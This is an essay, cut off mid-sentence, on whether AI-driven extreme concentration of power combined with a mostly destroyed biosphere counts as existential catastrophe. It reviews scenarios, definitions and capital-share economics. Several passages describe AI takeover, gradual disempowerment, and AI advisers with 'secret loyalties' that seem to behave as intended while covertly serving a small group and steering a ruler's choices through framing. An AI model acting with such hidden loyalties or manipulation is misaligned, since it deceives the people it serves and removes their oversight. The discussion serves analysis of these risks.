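# Extreme inequality of power and a mostly destroyed biosphere after transformative AI: a severe outcome short of existential catastrophe

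## The outcome and the terms needed to discuss it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many warnings about it concern AI systems that kill everyone or seize control. In another bad outcome, humanity survives, but very few people hold power and most of the biosphere (all living things on Earth and the ecosystems they form) is gone. Whether this is an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, depends a good deal on whether later people could undo it.

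Suppose machines took over most work some decades ago. Billions of people are alive, and they may be comfortable or poor. A few dozen or a few hundred people decide what the machines build, how each stretch of land is used, which laws hold and who gets what, and nobody outside the group can overrule them. Factories, power stations and computing centres have replaced forest, grassland and coast. Other life survives mainly where somebody uses it or likes it: crops, livestock, pets, a few parks and some frozen seeds. Microbes and weeds survive regardless. "Mostly destroyed" is a loose phrase, since a planet covered in crops would grow plenty of plant matter and have almost no wild species. A world with only remnants of both wild land and wild species is a clear enough case.

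Power is already very unequal, but it is still spread far more widely than it would be in this outcome. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and that the three richest men are worth over $1 trillion. Yet more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%.

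In an invented scenario from the 80,000 Hours profile, AI company executives quietly gain power over the US government. In 2029 a US company called Apex AI automates AI research. Fearing China, the government puts all American AI development under a nine-seat Oversight Council. Apex gets three of the seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the country's AI computing power, the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal fails. By 2035 the US economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. The executives could seize control openly, but they have no need to because they already steer every major decision through AI systems that draft the proposals, evaluate the options and filter the news.

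### Two halves that can come apart

The economy triples in the scenario, which includes nothing about the living world. This omission is fairly typical. People who write about AI and power mostly leave out ecology, while those who write about AI's environmental damage mostly leave out who will rule. Treating the two subjects separately is a reasonable starting point, because extreme inequality of power and the destruction of most of the biosphere could each happen without the other.

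| | Biosphere mostly kept | Biosphere mostly lost |
|---|---|---|
| Power shared widely | Many governments and voters hold growth on Earth within limits | Voters and competing firms agree to one more industrial district, year after year |
| Power with very few | A ruler who likes wilderness fences off whole continents | A few people rule over what is left |

Widely shared power does not guarantee that the biosphere survives (the top right cell). Democracies clear forests too, and a wide franchise does not by itself protect a beetle that no voter has heard of. Concentrated power does not guarantee destruction either (the bottom left cell), since a single person with total control who valued wild places could protect more land than any treaty. Anyone who claims that the two halves of the outcome go together therefore needs to argue for it. *Expert Assessment*, a 2025 study of AI's environmental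 risks, provides the beginnings of an argument. According to the study, the actors with the most influence over AI development have strong incentives to resist environmental regulation. But that claim is about companies facing regulators, and in the outcome discussed here there may be no regulators.

The closest match to the bottom right cell is exterminism, one of four possible successors to capitalism in Frase's (2016) *Four futures*, a short book of social speculation. Frase sorted them along two axes, hierarchy against equality and scarcity against abundance. He called them communism (equality and abundance), rentism (hierarchy and abundance), socialism (equality and scarcity) and exterminism (hierarchy and scarcity) (P2P Foundation Wiki, *Four Futures*). As Szetela summarises exterminism in a review, machines have replaced the workers and nobody has solved the ecological crisis. The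 rich live in automated enclaves amid a ruined landscape, and the poor are now "merely a danger and an inconvenience".

But Frase's grid doesn't quite fit, because it has no cell for a world that combines hierarchy, plenty and ecological ruin. His second axis is about how much people have, and he treats ecological failure as a cause of scarcity. The New Statesman reviewer points out that even rentism assumes somebody has dealt with climate change. With good enough machines, though, food from vats and air from filters might keep billions of people comfortable on a nearly dead planet.

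Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, gets the social damage and the ecological damage out of one mechanism. The paper is a thought experiment about superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at virtually everything. Pueyo assumes that engineers have solved the technical problem of giving AI the goals they intend, that technology is close to its limits, and that governments barely interfere with markets. Firms that keep more of their earnings grow faster and crowd out the rest. Summed over all firms, retained earnings are

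$$RE = F_{E}(R, L, K) - w \cdot L - (i + \delta) \cdot K - g$$

where $F$ is what firms produce from natural resources $R$, labour $L$ and capital $K$ under environmental conditions $E$; $w$ is wages, $i$ is the dividends and interest that firms pay to households, $\delta$ is depreciation and $g$ is net taxes. Competition squeezes every term with a minus sign. Wages fall to what keeps a worker alive and working, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. Taxes fall to whatever firms will agree to. Firms also get extremely efficient with resources, but that doesn't save the environment, because they put the savings into more growth (economists call this a rebound effect).

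Surprisingly, $i$ also goes to zero, because in this model a firm that pays dividends to human owners loses out to a firm that has no effective owners or belongs to other firms. Pueyo compares the remaining shareholders to parasites, which in nature die at high rates and persist only by breeding fast, something billionaires cannot do. Pueyo finds it encouraging that the elites would share everyone else's fate, since this gives the powerful a reason to oppose the whole development.

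If Pueyo is right, the bottom right cell is unstable, and the few at the top will not last either. But the argument depends on competition, and an owner or small clique that has already won faces no rival firm with lower payouts, so nothing selects against paying dividends. The conclusion has some force in the world Pueyo describes, which has many firms and weak states, but much less in the one at issue here, which somebody already controls. A world with a handful of rival owners, each afraid of the others, would fall in between and be harder to judge.

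### How far AI has come

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, not its intelligence, so an AI model could pass every examination and still not qualify if the economy barely changed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates what might qualify. It claims that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and it imagines the century from 1925 happening ten times faster. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would take place in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours.

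People would not speed up along with the machines. According to the same paper, this is equivalent to keeping the century at its normal length but having everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. This affects power because elections, court cases and treaty negotiations run at human speed, and a small group whose AI systems work around the clock need not wait for them. Physical production might also accelerate once machines can build more machines without human labour (an industrial explosion), and most of the danger to ecosystems comes from this.

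In early 2023, the best AI models did little better than guess on a test of graduate-level science questions. By early 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports, the best models outscored people with or working towards a doctorate in the subject. The paper also estimates that effective training compute, which combines better hardware, better algorithms and better use of finished models, is growing more than thirtyfold a year. Forecasts of when AI will be able to do all human work are much less certain. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which top AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, and a 50% chance that it would automate all human occupations by 2116. Neither date deserves much weight, because the two questions sound nearly the same and the answers are 69 years apart.

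The supply chain is at least as informative as the test scores about who would hold the power. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the computing capacity for AI. But a large market share doesn't by itself let a company that sells chips to any buyer decide how they are used.

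### Power, wealth and shares

Stead and Hobbs, adapting a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Someone who gets their way only because everyone happens to agree has not shown power. For inequality of power, the relevant resistance comes from other people, so the question is whose wishes prevail when wishes conflict.

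Wealth often helps people gain power, but a person's share of wealth can differ greatly from their share of power. Suppose each share in a company carries one vote and a simple majority settles every question. If one person owns 51% of the shares and another owns 49%, the first is only about 4% richer but decides everything. If three people instead own 49%, 49% and 2%, no one has a majority alone but any two have one together, so the holder of 2% has as much voting power as either of the others, with less than a twentieth of the wealth. You can therefore learn little about who has control from the distribution of wealth unless you also know the rule that converts wealth into control.

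People want power for its own sake as well as for what it gets them. Frase, quoted in the New Statesman, suggests that some human labour might survive full automation because "having power over others is, for many powerful people, its own reward". A ruler like this could distribute goods generously and still refuse to share any decisions.

The difference between relative and absolute position also matters. One person might start with almost nothing in an economy of size 1 and end up with 99% of the total, while everyone else becomes a hundred times richer. The others would then hold 100 units and the one person 9,900, in an economy of size 10,000. Everyone can therefore gain enormously while the distribution becomes extremely unequal. Growth does not increase everyone's control in the same way. If one person settles 99 out of every 100 contested decisions, everyone else together settles one,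 and no amount of growth gives them a say in the other 99. For example, a family with a hundred times its old income still has no say in whether the last stretch of wild coast becomes a port.

The hundredfold income might not guarantee enough food. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote an early book on superintelligence, argued in 2014 that even a tiny share of an astronomically large economy would make the unemployed rich. Pueyo objects that this depends on what grows. If growth happens mostly in virtual goods, while food still needs land and water that other users are bidding for, food prices rise and a tiny share of income buys very little food. Pueyo cites the role of biofuels in recent famines. The objection isn't decisive, since cheap energy and better technology might ease the limits on food. But it connects the two halves of the outcome, because the less living nature remains, the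 more people's survival depends on their position relative to others.

Sources also differ on what makes concentration of power "extreme". In the 80,000 Hours profile, it means that a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Stead and Hobbs's definition requires that AI enable one actor or a small group to acquire enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and that the arrangement be so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. That last condition makes extreme concentration irreversible by definition. It seems better to treat lock-in (a state of affairs so stable that later people cannot change it) as a further possibility that needs its own argument. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives one, arguing that persuasion, surveillance and autonomous weapons could let small groups lock in their control, perhaps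 permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone establishes neither catastrophe nor permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who claims either must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail.

### Where human rule ends

In an AI takeover, AI systems rather than humans come to hold decisive control. The outcome discussed here does not require a takeover, because AI can shift power among people without acting independently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* highlights cases in which the technology behaves just as its operators intend. To the people living under it, a coup by a general with an obedient robot army may look much like a coup by the robots, although somebody could order the general's army to stand down.

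Gradual disempowerment is closer to this outcome. In this scenario, AI systems take over jobs, then more and more of the economy, then the running of institutions, and humanity as a whole loses influence. This can happen without a revolt, a plot or anyone intending it, because people and organisations keep choosing AI when it is cheaper or better. Eventually, human wishes have little effect on what happens.

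*Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of research notes, classifies these possibilities by whether humans or AIs end up with the power, and by whether somebody sought that result or it emerged from a process that no one was steering. In an AI takeover in the usual sense, AIs seek power and get it. In gradual disempowerment, AIs also end up with the power, but through an emergent process. Power can become concentrated in human hands either way, through a coup or through the accumulation of wealth. The notes add that power could shift away from humans without becoming concentrated, since a great many AI systems might share it. The world could then be politically quite pluralistic, but with humans excluded.

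People could lose power and still live well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, describes a future in which humanity survives with an excellent quality of life while AIs hold nearly all the resources of the reachable universe. It argues that AIs with even a slight regard for humans would keep them well, because doing so would take so few resources. A commenter replies that a superintelligence might find it most efficient to turn the biosphere into computing hardware, and that humanity could still be preserved if people had first become digital copies. Humans could therefore survive the loss of the biosphere under AI rule as well as under human rule.

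*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) argues that whether a few humans or AIs rule hardly matters to anyone outside the ruling group. Almost all individuals already live at the mercy of decisions they cannot influence, and a world that AIs manage might feel much the same to them. This is hard to dispute when applied to one person's vote, but it overlooks what people can do in numbers. Stead and Hobbs point out that people have historically had leverage because rulers needed their labour, their custom, their service in armies and their cooperation in government. Automation could remove that leverage whether a few humans or many machines end up in power, so for most people the two outcomes are alike in the respect that matters most day to day. The rulers themselves would still differ, since a human ruler needs breathable air, may have children, and can come to care about forests.

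The line between human and AI rule is hard to draw when a ruler holds every formal power but does whatever the AI advisers suggest. Some of the literature blurs this distinction. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) discusses an "AI-tocracy" in which encoded rules become the ultimate authority and humans merely carry them out, but the same passage describes power concentrating in the corporations and technocratic elites that design and own the systems. These are different regimes, because if the owners can rewrite the rules and keep the new ones in force, they hold the ultimate authority.

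The definition of power suggests testing whether a ruler has it by asking what would happen if the ruler refused a recommendation from the AI advisers. If the advisers are good at working out what the ruler wants, and a refusal stops them, then the ruler rules, much as a president who always agrees with an excellent chief of staff is still president. If the army, the ministries and the factories carry on despite the refusal, an AI takeover has happened, even if a human still signs the orders. Pueyo imagines governments of this second sort, whose decisions are increasingly automated whether or not human policymakers keep some nominal power. In the Apex scenario, the other members of the Oversight Council have seats and votes, but their advisers secretly serve the Apex executives. Humans still rule, but fewer of them than the council's membership suggests. 80,000 Hours uses the term "secret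 loyalties" for AI systems that, like these advisers, appear to behave as intended while they further the ends of a particular person or small group.

The test works badly when the ruler never says no because the advisers shape what the ruler wants. People's answers depend on how a question is put to them, and an adviser that can predict someone well enough could get a yes to almost anything by choosing the wording and order of its questions. Even a loyal adviser can't wholly avoid influencing the answer, since it has to present the choice somehow. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* describes a messy spectrum between human and AI power, on which it usually isn't worth drawing a precise line, and that seems right for cases like this one. A rough guide is whether the aims the ruler held before the advisers arrived still predict what happens. They probably don't if a ruler who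 had always loved forests approves a series of plausible plans that together give up the last of them. Outsiders would struggle to tell such a case from an ordinary change of mind, and the ruler might too.

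## What makes a catastrophe existential

Many people use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an article from the technology think tank IEET, quotes the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which described such a risk as one that "threatens the existence of our entire species". By that standard, a world with billions of living people has not suffered an existential catastrophe, even if power is extremely unequal and most of the biosphere has been destroyed.

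Several philosophers who work on the subject think it is too narrow to count only extinction as an existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano fills the air with ash, farming fails for decades and everyone dies. The worst of the damage came when the regime took hold, because from then on something was bound to kill everyone eventually, but under the narrow definition only the eruption counts as the existential catastrophe.

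### Lost potential

The most common definitions of existential catastrophe refer to humanity's potential. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) started this tradition by defining an existential risk as one where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". It sorts risks by whether they affect one person, a region or group, or everyone, and by whether the damage is endurable or terminal. Existential risks are terminal and affect everyone. People can recover from endurable damage or find ways to live with it, while terminal damage kills them or cripples them permanently, as a life sentence does to a prisoner or a genocide to a people.

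Bostrom divided existential disasters into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people live on but never develop into the far more capable beings they might have become. In a "shriek", they do develop, but reach only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value. Rule by a very few people looks most like a shriek. One of Bostrom's examples is a small group that controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and creates a world that reflects only the group's idiosyncratic values. Whether this counts as a shriek, he wrote, depends on what those values are.

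Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept the core of the definition and tightened it. Extinction now has to be "premature", and the thing destroyed is the "potential for desirable future development". The paper replaces the old categories with four classes built around technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that could feasibly be reached:

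- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them permanently.

"Humanity" here means intelligent life that originated on Earth, so descendants who no longer belonged to our species would still count. "Irremediably" means that nobody could feasibly fix the flaw later, and "dismally" means that only a small part of the possible value could ever come about. You need a view about what is worth having to call a realisation flawed or prospects ruined, but not to tell whether humanity has died out or stagnated.

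Toby Ord's definition is the shortest. He defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Greaves 2023, *Concepts of existential catastrophe*). *The precipice* (Ord 2020) divides such catastrophes into extinction, which leaves a world without humans; unrecoverable collapse, which leaves a world without civilisation; and unrecoverable dystopia, which leaves civilisation intact but the world permanently terrible, with little or no value. If a future under a few rulers belongs in any of these categories, it is unrecoverable dystopia.

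### Lost expected value

Definitions like these are hard to apply when nobody knows how long a bad situation will last. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a totalitarian regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. Not counting this as an existential catastrophe would exclude the kind of event that people who worry about existential catastrophes want to prevent. But if it does count and humanity then escapes, the loss of potential wasn't permanent.

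Their solution is to define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. By this definition, the start of the regime is an existential catastrophe, and later losing the remaining hope of escape would be another. An escape would be an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that makes expected value much higher.

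Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, makes this precise. An event $C$ is an existential catastrophe if

$$E[V, p] - E[V, p_C] > \alpha \,\big(E[V, p] - E[V, p_X]\big)$$

Here $V$ is the value of how things go, $p$ is the set of probabilities that the evidence supports, and $X$ is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. The subscripts mark how the probabilities would shift if $C$ or $X$ happened. The left side is the loss from $C$, and the bracket on the right is the loss from extinction, so $C$ counts as existential if the first loss is more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the second. Greaves admits that $\alpha$ is somewhat arbitrary and thinks either 90% or 50% would be reasonable.

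Greaves calculates $p_C$ by asking what $C$ would bring about, and ignores what $C$ would reveal about things that had already happened. Suppose a dictatorship is secretly permanent, and the public has good reason to hope for its overthrow until somebody leaks the truth. Expectations fall sharply on the day of the leak, but the leak doesn't make anything worse. This version of the definition therefore counts the takeover as the catastrophe, and not the leak.

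Greaves also argues that "potential", properly defined, amounts to expected value. If it meant the value of the best future still possible, almost nothing could reduce it, since even an extinct humanity might conceivably reappear through a quantum fluctuation, and a dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling would leave humanity's potential unchanged. If it meant how well things would go if humanity behaved as well as it could, a permanent dictatorship would barely reduce it, because we would be assuming away the bad behaviour that makes the dictatorship permanent. This seems a good argument for including probabilities in the definition, although we would still need a way to estimate them.

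### Scale of harm, permanence and size

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm across the world, whether or not the world later recovers. People usually measure the harm in deaths or economic losses. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an online essay, quotes a threshold Bostrom has used for a devastating technology: a fall in world GDP of more than 50% lasting more than a decade. A slump like that would be a global catastrophe even if everyone were richer than ever a century later. A regime could also limit humanity forever while the economy grew well every year.

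A catastrophe is existential only if the loss is permanent and takes away most of what humanity could have achieved. Bostrom's definitions include both conditions, with the
 words "permanently and drastically" in 2002 and "dismally and irremediably" in 2013. Ord's short definition doesn't mention permanence, but Greaves notes that Ord's discussion makes clear he intends it. The expected-value definition requires only that the loss be large.

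Mass suffering alone doesn't meet the conditions. Bostrom classes a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, as "extremely horrible" but endurable for humanity as a whole, though terminal for many of the people and groups caught up in it. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that genocide also fits his definition, because its perpetrators try to change the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human from the Earth. Genocide does cause a permanent loss, and a regime that imposed its programme on the whole world forever would plainly qualify. But Bostrom's definition also requires the loss to be drastic for humanity as a whole, and most genocides, appalling as they are, have left most of humanity's possible futures open.

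Greaves describes a deliberately unrealistic case in which a catastrophe causes an enormous loss of value but not a permanent one. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people in this century and tortures all of them. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. With enough victims, this could lower expected value as much as extinction would, so it counts as an existential catastrophe under the expected-value definition, but not under one that requires the loss to persist through the rest of humanity's future. Greaves suggests that we might want to add a permanence condition for this reason, since none of the cases people worry about looks like a short spike of suffering.

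Ecological ruin fails to qualify as existential for a different reason. The loss of a species may be permanent, and can outlast any government, but it takes a separate argument to show that humanity's potential has also been permanently lost. In 2002 Bostrom listed threats to biodiversity among the endurable global risks, and he thought biodiversity loss was too unlikely to kill everyone to include among his bangs. He did include ecological destruction among his crunches, but in combination with another disaster. If something else destroyed modern technology, the survivors might be unable to rebuild it in a depleted world.

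The 2013 paper's closest example to a mostly dead Earth is a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technological powers that nobody uses. Bostrom expects general agreement that this would be an existential catastrophe if nobody reversed it. It isn't clear that the wrecked ecosystem is much of the reason. If the same few miserable people, with the same unused powers, lived in a flourishing rainforest, the future would still be dismally flawed.

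All of this measures ecological damage mainly by its effects on people, but Bostrom also considers that biodiversity might be valuable for its own sake. He argues that if we are unsure whether a loss of species that harms nobody is bad, but sure that it isn't good, we have some reason to prevent it. For that loss to be an existential catastrophe, though, the value of the species would have to be comparable to most of the value of humanity's future, and few people who care about biodiversity would claim that.

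### Dying and having a bad future

Arguments about AI often blur these distinctions by using the word "doom" for several outcomes. In *My views on “doom”* (April 2023), Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, separates dying from having a bad future, which he identifies with extinction risk and existential risk respectively. AI systems might take over without killing everyone, for instance. He thought such a takeover might not be objectively terrible, but that it would be pretty bad in expectation because humanity would have given up control over its destiny. He also distinguishes between dying from AI itself and dying soon afterwards of something else, in a world that AI had sped up.

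In 2023, Christiano put the probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. This included 22% for AI takeover, 9% for most humans dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other failures, such as unwise commitments or a permanent dystopia. He put the probability that most humans would die at 20%, with 11 points coming from takeover, so 26 of the 46 points were for ruined futures in which most people survive. A permanent human oligarchy would presumably belong in the 15%, but so would several unrelated disasters, so it is hard to infer from the figures how likely he thought it was. Christiano called them best guesses, and they are now mainly useful as a record of how one prominent researcher divided up the problem.

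Vladimir Nesov's *Levels of Doom* distinguishes eutopia, disempowerment and extinction. In eutopia, people who want to become far more capable have the resources and freedom to do so, with no permanent limit on how much they matter. Disempowerment, the middle level, is awkward because some people hear the word and think of extinction, while others notice that they are already powerless and reasonably content, and conclude that the future would be fine. Nesov thinks this makes it harder to disagree productively, since an objection to a forecast of extinction may not apply to the same argument for expecting disempowerment.

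Nesov treats AIs as the likely rulers, and the scheme is harder to apply when the rulers are human. A few dozen people would have no ceiling while everyone else would have a very low one, so the world would be eutopia for the rulers and disempowerment for everyone else.

### Four test cases

The definitions agree that a lifeless planet would be an existential catastrophe and that a passing recession would not. The table applies them to four hypothetical worlds to show where they disagree. The first column of answers uses Bostrom's definitions (his two papers give the same answers for all four worlds), the next uses Ord's three categories, and the last uses the expected-value definition.

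| | Permanent and drastic loss of potential | Extinction, collapse or dystopia without recovery | Loss of a large fraction of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| An autocracy that falls after 200 years | No | No | Yes, if its fall was unlikely at the start |
| A permanent autocracy with decent aims | Yes, if it halts technology early; otherwise it depends on the value of self-rule | Probably not | Depends on how much value is lost |
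| An equal society in space above a sterile Earth | No | No | No, unless the habitats are fragile or other life has enormous value |
| A free society on an Earth that has lost 90% of its species | No | No | No, unless the loss badly damages human prospects or the species have enormous value |

Under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, an autocracy that falls after 200 years is terrible but recoverable, provided it did nothing irreversible. Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and 200 years is 0.00002% of that. Bostrom's 2013 paper describes even several million years as a brief delay in this context.

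Under the expected-value definition, whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe depends on how likely the autocracy was, at its start, to eventually fall. Suppose extinction is worth 0, the future without the takeover is worth 100, and the autocracy would be worth 5 if it lasted forever. If it had a 1% chance of falling, the takeover cut expected value from 100 to about 6, which is an existential catastrophe under either of Greaves's thresholds. If it had a 25% chance, expected value dropped to about 29, which is enough under the 50% threshold but not under the 90% one. If the chance was above 47%, the takeover doesn't count under either. The definition can therefore classify takeovers differently even if the 200 years that followed were the same, which is strange in retrospect but sensible when deciding how hard to resist a takeover.

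A permanent autocracy with decent aims is permanent by definition, so whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on how much is lost. If the ruler lets humanity reach technological maturity and fills the future with good lives, the outcome isn't dismal by Bostrom's standard unless self-rule makes up a very large part of what matters. Bostrom allows for this kind of possibility, since he mentions futures with vast numbers of happy minds that lack "some other crucial ingredient". Ord's dystopia has to be terrible, so a pleasant autocracy probably isn't one.

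Suppose the decent ruler thinks people already have enough technology and freezes it at a comfortable level forever. Under the 2013 definition, this is permanent stagnation and therefore an existential catastrophe, even if everybody is happy. It doesn't fit neatly into any of Ord's three categories, though it might still meet his shorter definition. Cremer and Kemp criticise the dominant definitions as "techno-utopian" in *Democratising Risk*, and their criticism has some force here. Somebody who thinks a good future is a modest, stable life on Earth wouldn't consider the freeze itself a catastrophe, and their only objection, if they had one, would be that people didn't get to vote on it.

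The ruler's aims may also be unknown. A commenter on the post *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* imagined an AI-stabilised dictatorship in which one immortal human holds all political power. The commenter argued that this future isn't good, but that whether it is irreversibly bad depends on that person's psychology. If our evidence supports even odds between a decent ruler who would make the future worth 70 and a cruel one who would make it worth 5, expected value falls from 100 to 37.5. The takeover is then an existential catastrophe under the 50% threshold, even if the ruler turns out to be decent.

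*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts permanent disempowerment as an existential endpoint even if people survive and prosper. It occurs when humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it. This would cover the decent autocracy if "humanity" means people in general, but not if one human's influence is enough to count as humanity's.

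The case of a society living in space above a sterile Earth is easier to classify, at least for anyone who measures value mainly by how well people live. Greaves holds that physical location has no intrinsic moral importance, so an uninhabitable Earth isn't an existential catastrophe if people live equally well elsewhere. Measures of global catastrophe based on deaths and GDP also might not capture the destruction of all life on Earth's surface if everyone left in time and the economy kept growing.

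If the habitats were so fragile that the move gave humanity a 60% chance of dying out within a century, when it would otherwise have been safe, the move would immediately destroy about 60% of expected value and count as an existential catastrophe under the 50% threshold. Under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, the move would create a grave existential risk, but the catastrophe would occur only if the habitats failed.

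The free society on an Earth that has lost 90% of its species still governs itself and can still change course, and none of the definitions counts the missing species as lost human potential. But Greaves's examples of existential catastrophe include climate change that permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction any closer. Losing species could do the same if farming or clean water depended on those species and nothing could replace them, although a society that could settle space might make up for the loss by supporting more people there.

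If a few people hold power and most of the biosphere is gone, the usual reasons for ranking the outcome below existential catastrophe are that regimes fall and that people can get by without most other species. Either assumption could be wrong, and no definition can settle whether it is. That depends on how likely people outside the ruling group, or their descendants, are to ever regain control, and on how much a civilisation could still achieve after losing most of the living world, some of it perhaps permanently.

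## How ownership could concentrate when machines do the work

A few people could come to hold most of the world's power without a coup, by owning the machines that do the work. Most people live mainly on wages, which are hard to concentrate because everyone has only one body and one working day, but there is no such limit on how much one person can own. How concentrated income becomes therefore depends largely on the capital share, the part of total income that goes to owners of assets rather than workers. In developed countries it has historically been between 20% and 40%. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that full automation would push it towards 100%.

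The worry is old. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery would not hurt workers, but by 1821 he had changed his mind (Krugman 2026, *Technology, Capital and Skills*). For most of the two centuries since, however, wages have risen as the use of machines has grown.

### Machines that need no workers

Trammell and Patel's essay reconsiders the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because machines have needed people to run them. A worker with two hands, for example, has little use for a third hammer. So as owners accumulate capital, each piece of it earns less, and workers earn more because they are scarce relative to tools. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert in which a few people own all the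 oases. If the owners dig wells until water is plentiful, they sell much more of it, but the price falls so far that they earn less in total.

Economists usually describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

$$Y = \left(a K^{\rho} + (1-a) L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $a$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The elasticity $\sigma$ measures how readily firms swap workers for machines when machines get relatively cheaper. If markets are competitive, an hour of work or of machine time earns what it adds to output, and so

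$$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labour income}} = \frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\rho}$$

If $\sigma$ is below 1, $\rho$ is negative, and adding machines lowers the capital share. If $\sigma$ is above 1, $\rho$ is positive, and adding machines raises it. For example, suppose the capital share starts at 40% and the amount of capital per worker rises a hundredfold, with no other change in technology:

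| | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 1.7 times as high | 21 times as high |
| Wages | 2.7 times as high | 4.6 times as high |
| Income from capital | Falls by 97% | 46 times as high |
| Capital share | Falls from 40% to 0.7% | Rises from 40% to 87% |

Wages rise more in the second column than in the first, even though workers end up with only 13% of all income. So workers don't necessarily get poorer when labour's share of income collapses. But they might if machines become able to do whole jobs, because employers would then have little reason to pay a person more than the machine costs to run.

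Most of the evidence so far puts $\sigma$ below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital doesn't easily replace labour in the US economy. They also point out that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which would be a strange priority if labour weren't the bottleneck. But these estimates come from machines that need operators, so they are weak evidence about machines that can work without them.

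An elasticity above 1 isn't enough to take the capital share all the way to 100%. The amount of capital per worker also has to keep growing forever. In the formula above, the return on an extra machine falls towards $a^{1/\rho}$ as machines accumulate, and growth continues without new technology only if

$$s \cdot a^{1/\rho} > \delta$$

where $s$ is the fraction of output that people save and $\delta$ is the rate at which machines wear out. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that the elasticity at which this becomes possible lies somewhere above 1, depending on the other parameters, and that machines needn't be perfect substitutes for people.

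### Who owns the capital now

A capital share of 100% would be very good for everyone if everyone owned an equal share of the world's capital, but ownership is far from equal. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. According to Trammell and Patel, the US Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014, so if Americans lived only off their present wealth, US incomes would be more unequal than those of any country on record.

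The concentration would probably be worse than that, because people own different kinds of capital. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes, which contribute nothing to the production of chips or robots. Company shares are much more closely tied to that production, and the richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares held by households, while the poorest half own 1%. Ownership of start-ups is even more concentrated, because ordinary savers mostly can't invest in private companies. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19%.

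### Diverging fortunes

Trammell and Patel think inequality would settle at some very high level, perhaps an income Gini of 0.95, if everybody faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and was never lucky. If some people persistently save more or earn higher returns, inequality never settles at any level.

Take two families with equal fortunes in an automated economy where capital returns 20% a year. The first reinvests 90% of its income and the second reinvests 50%, so their wealth grows at 18% and 10% a year. With continuous compounding, the ratio between them after 50 years is

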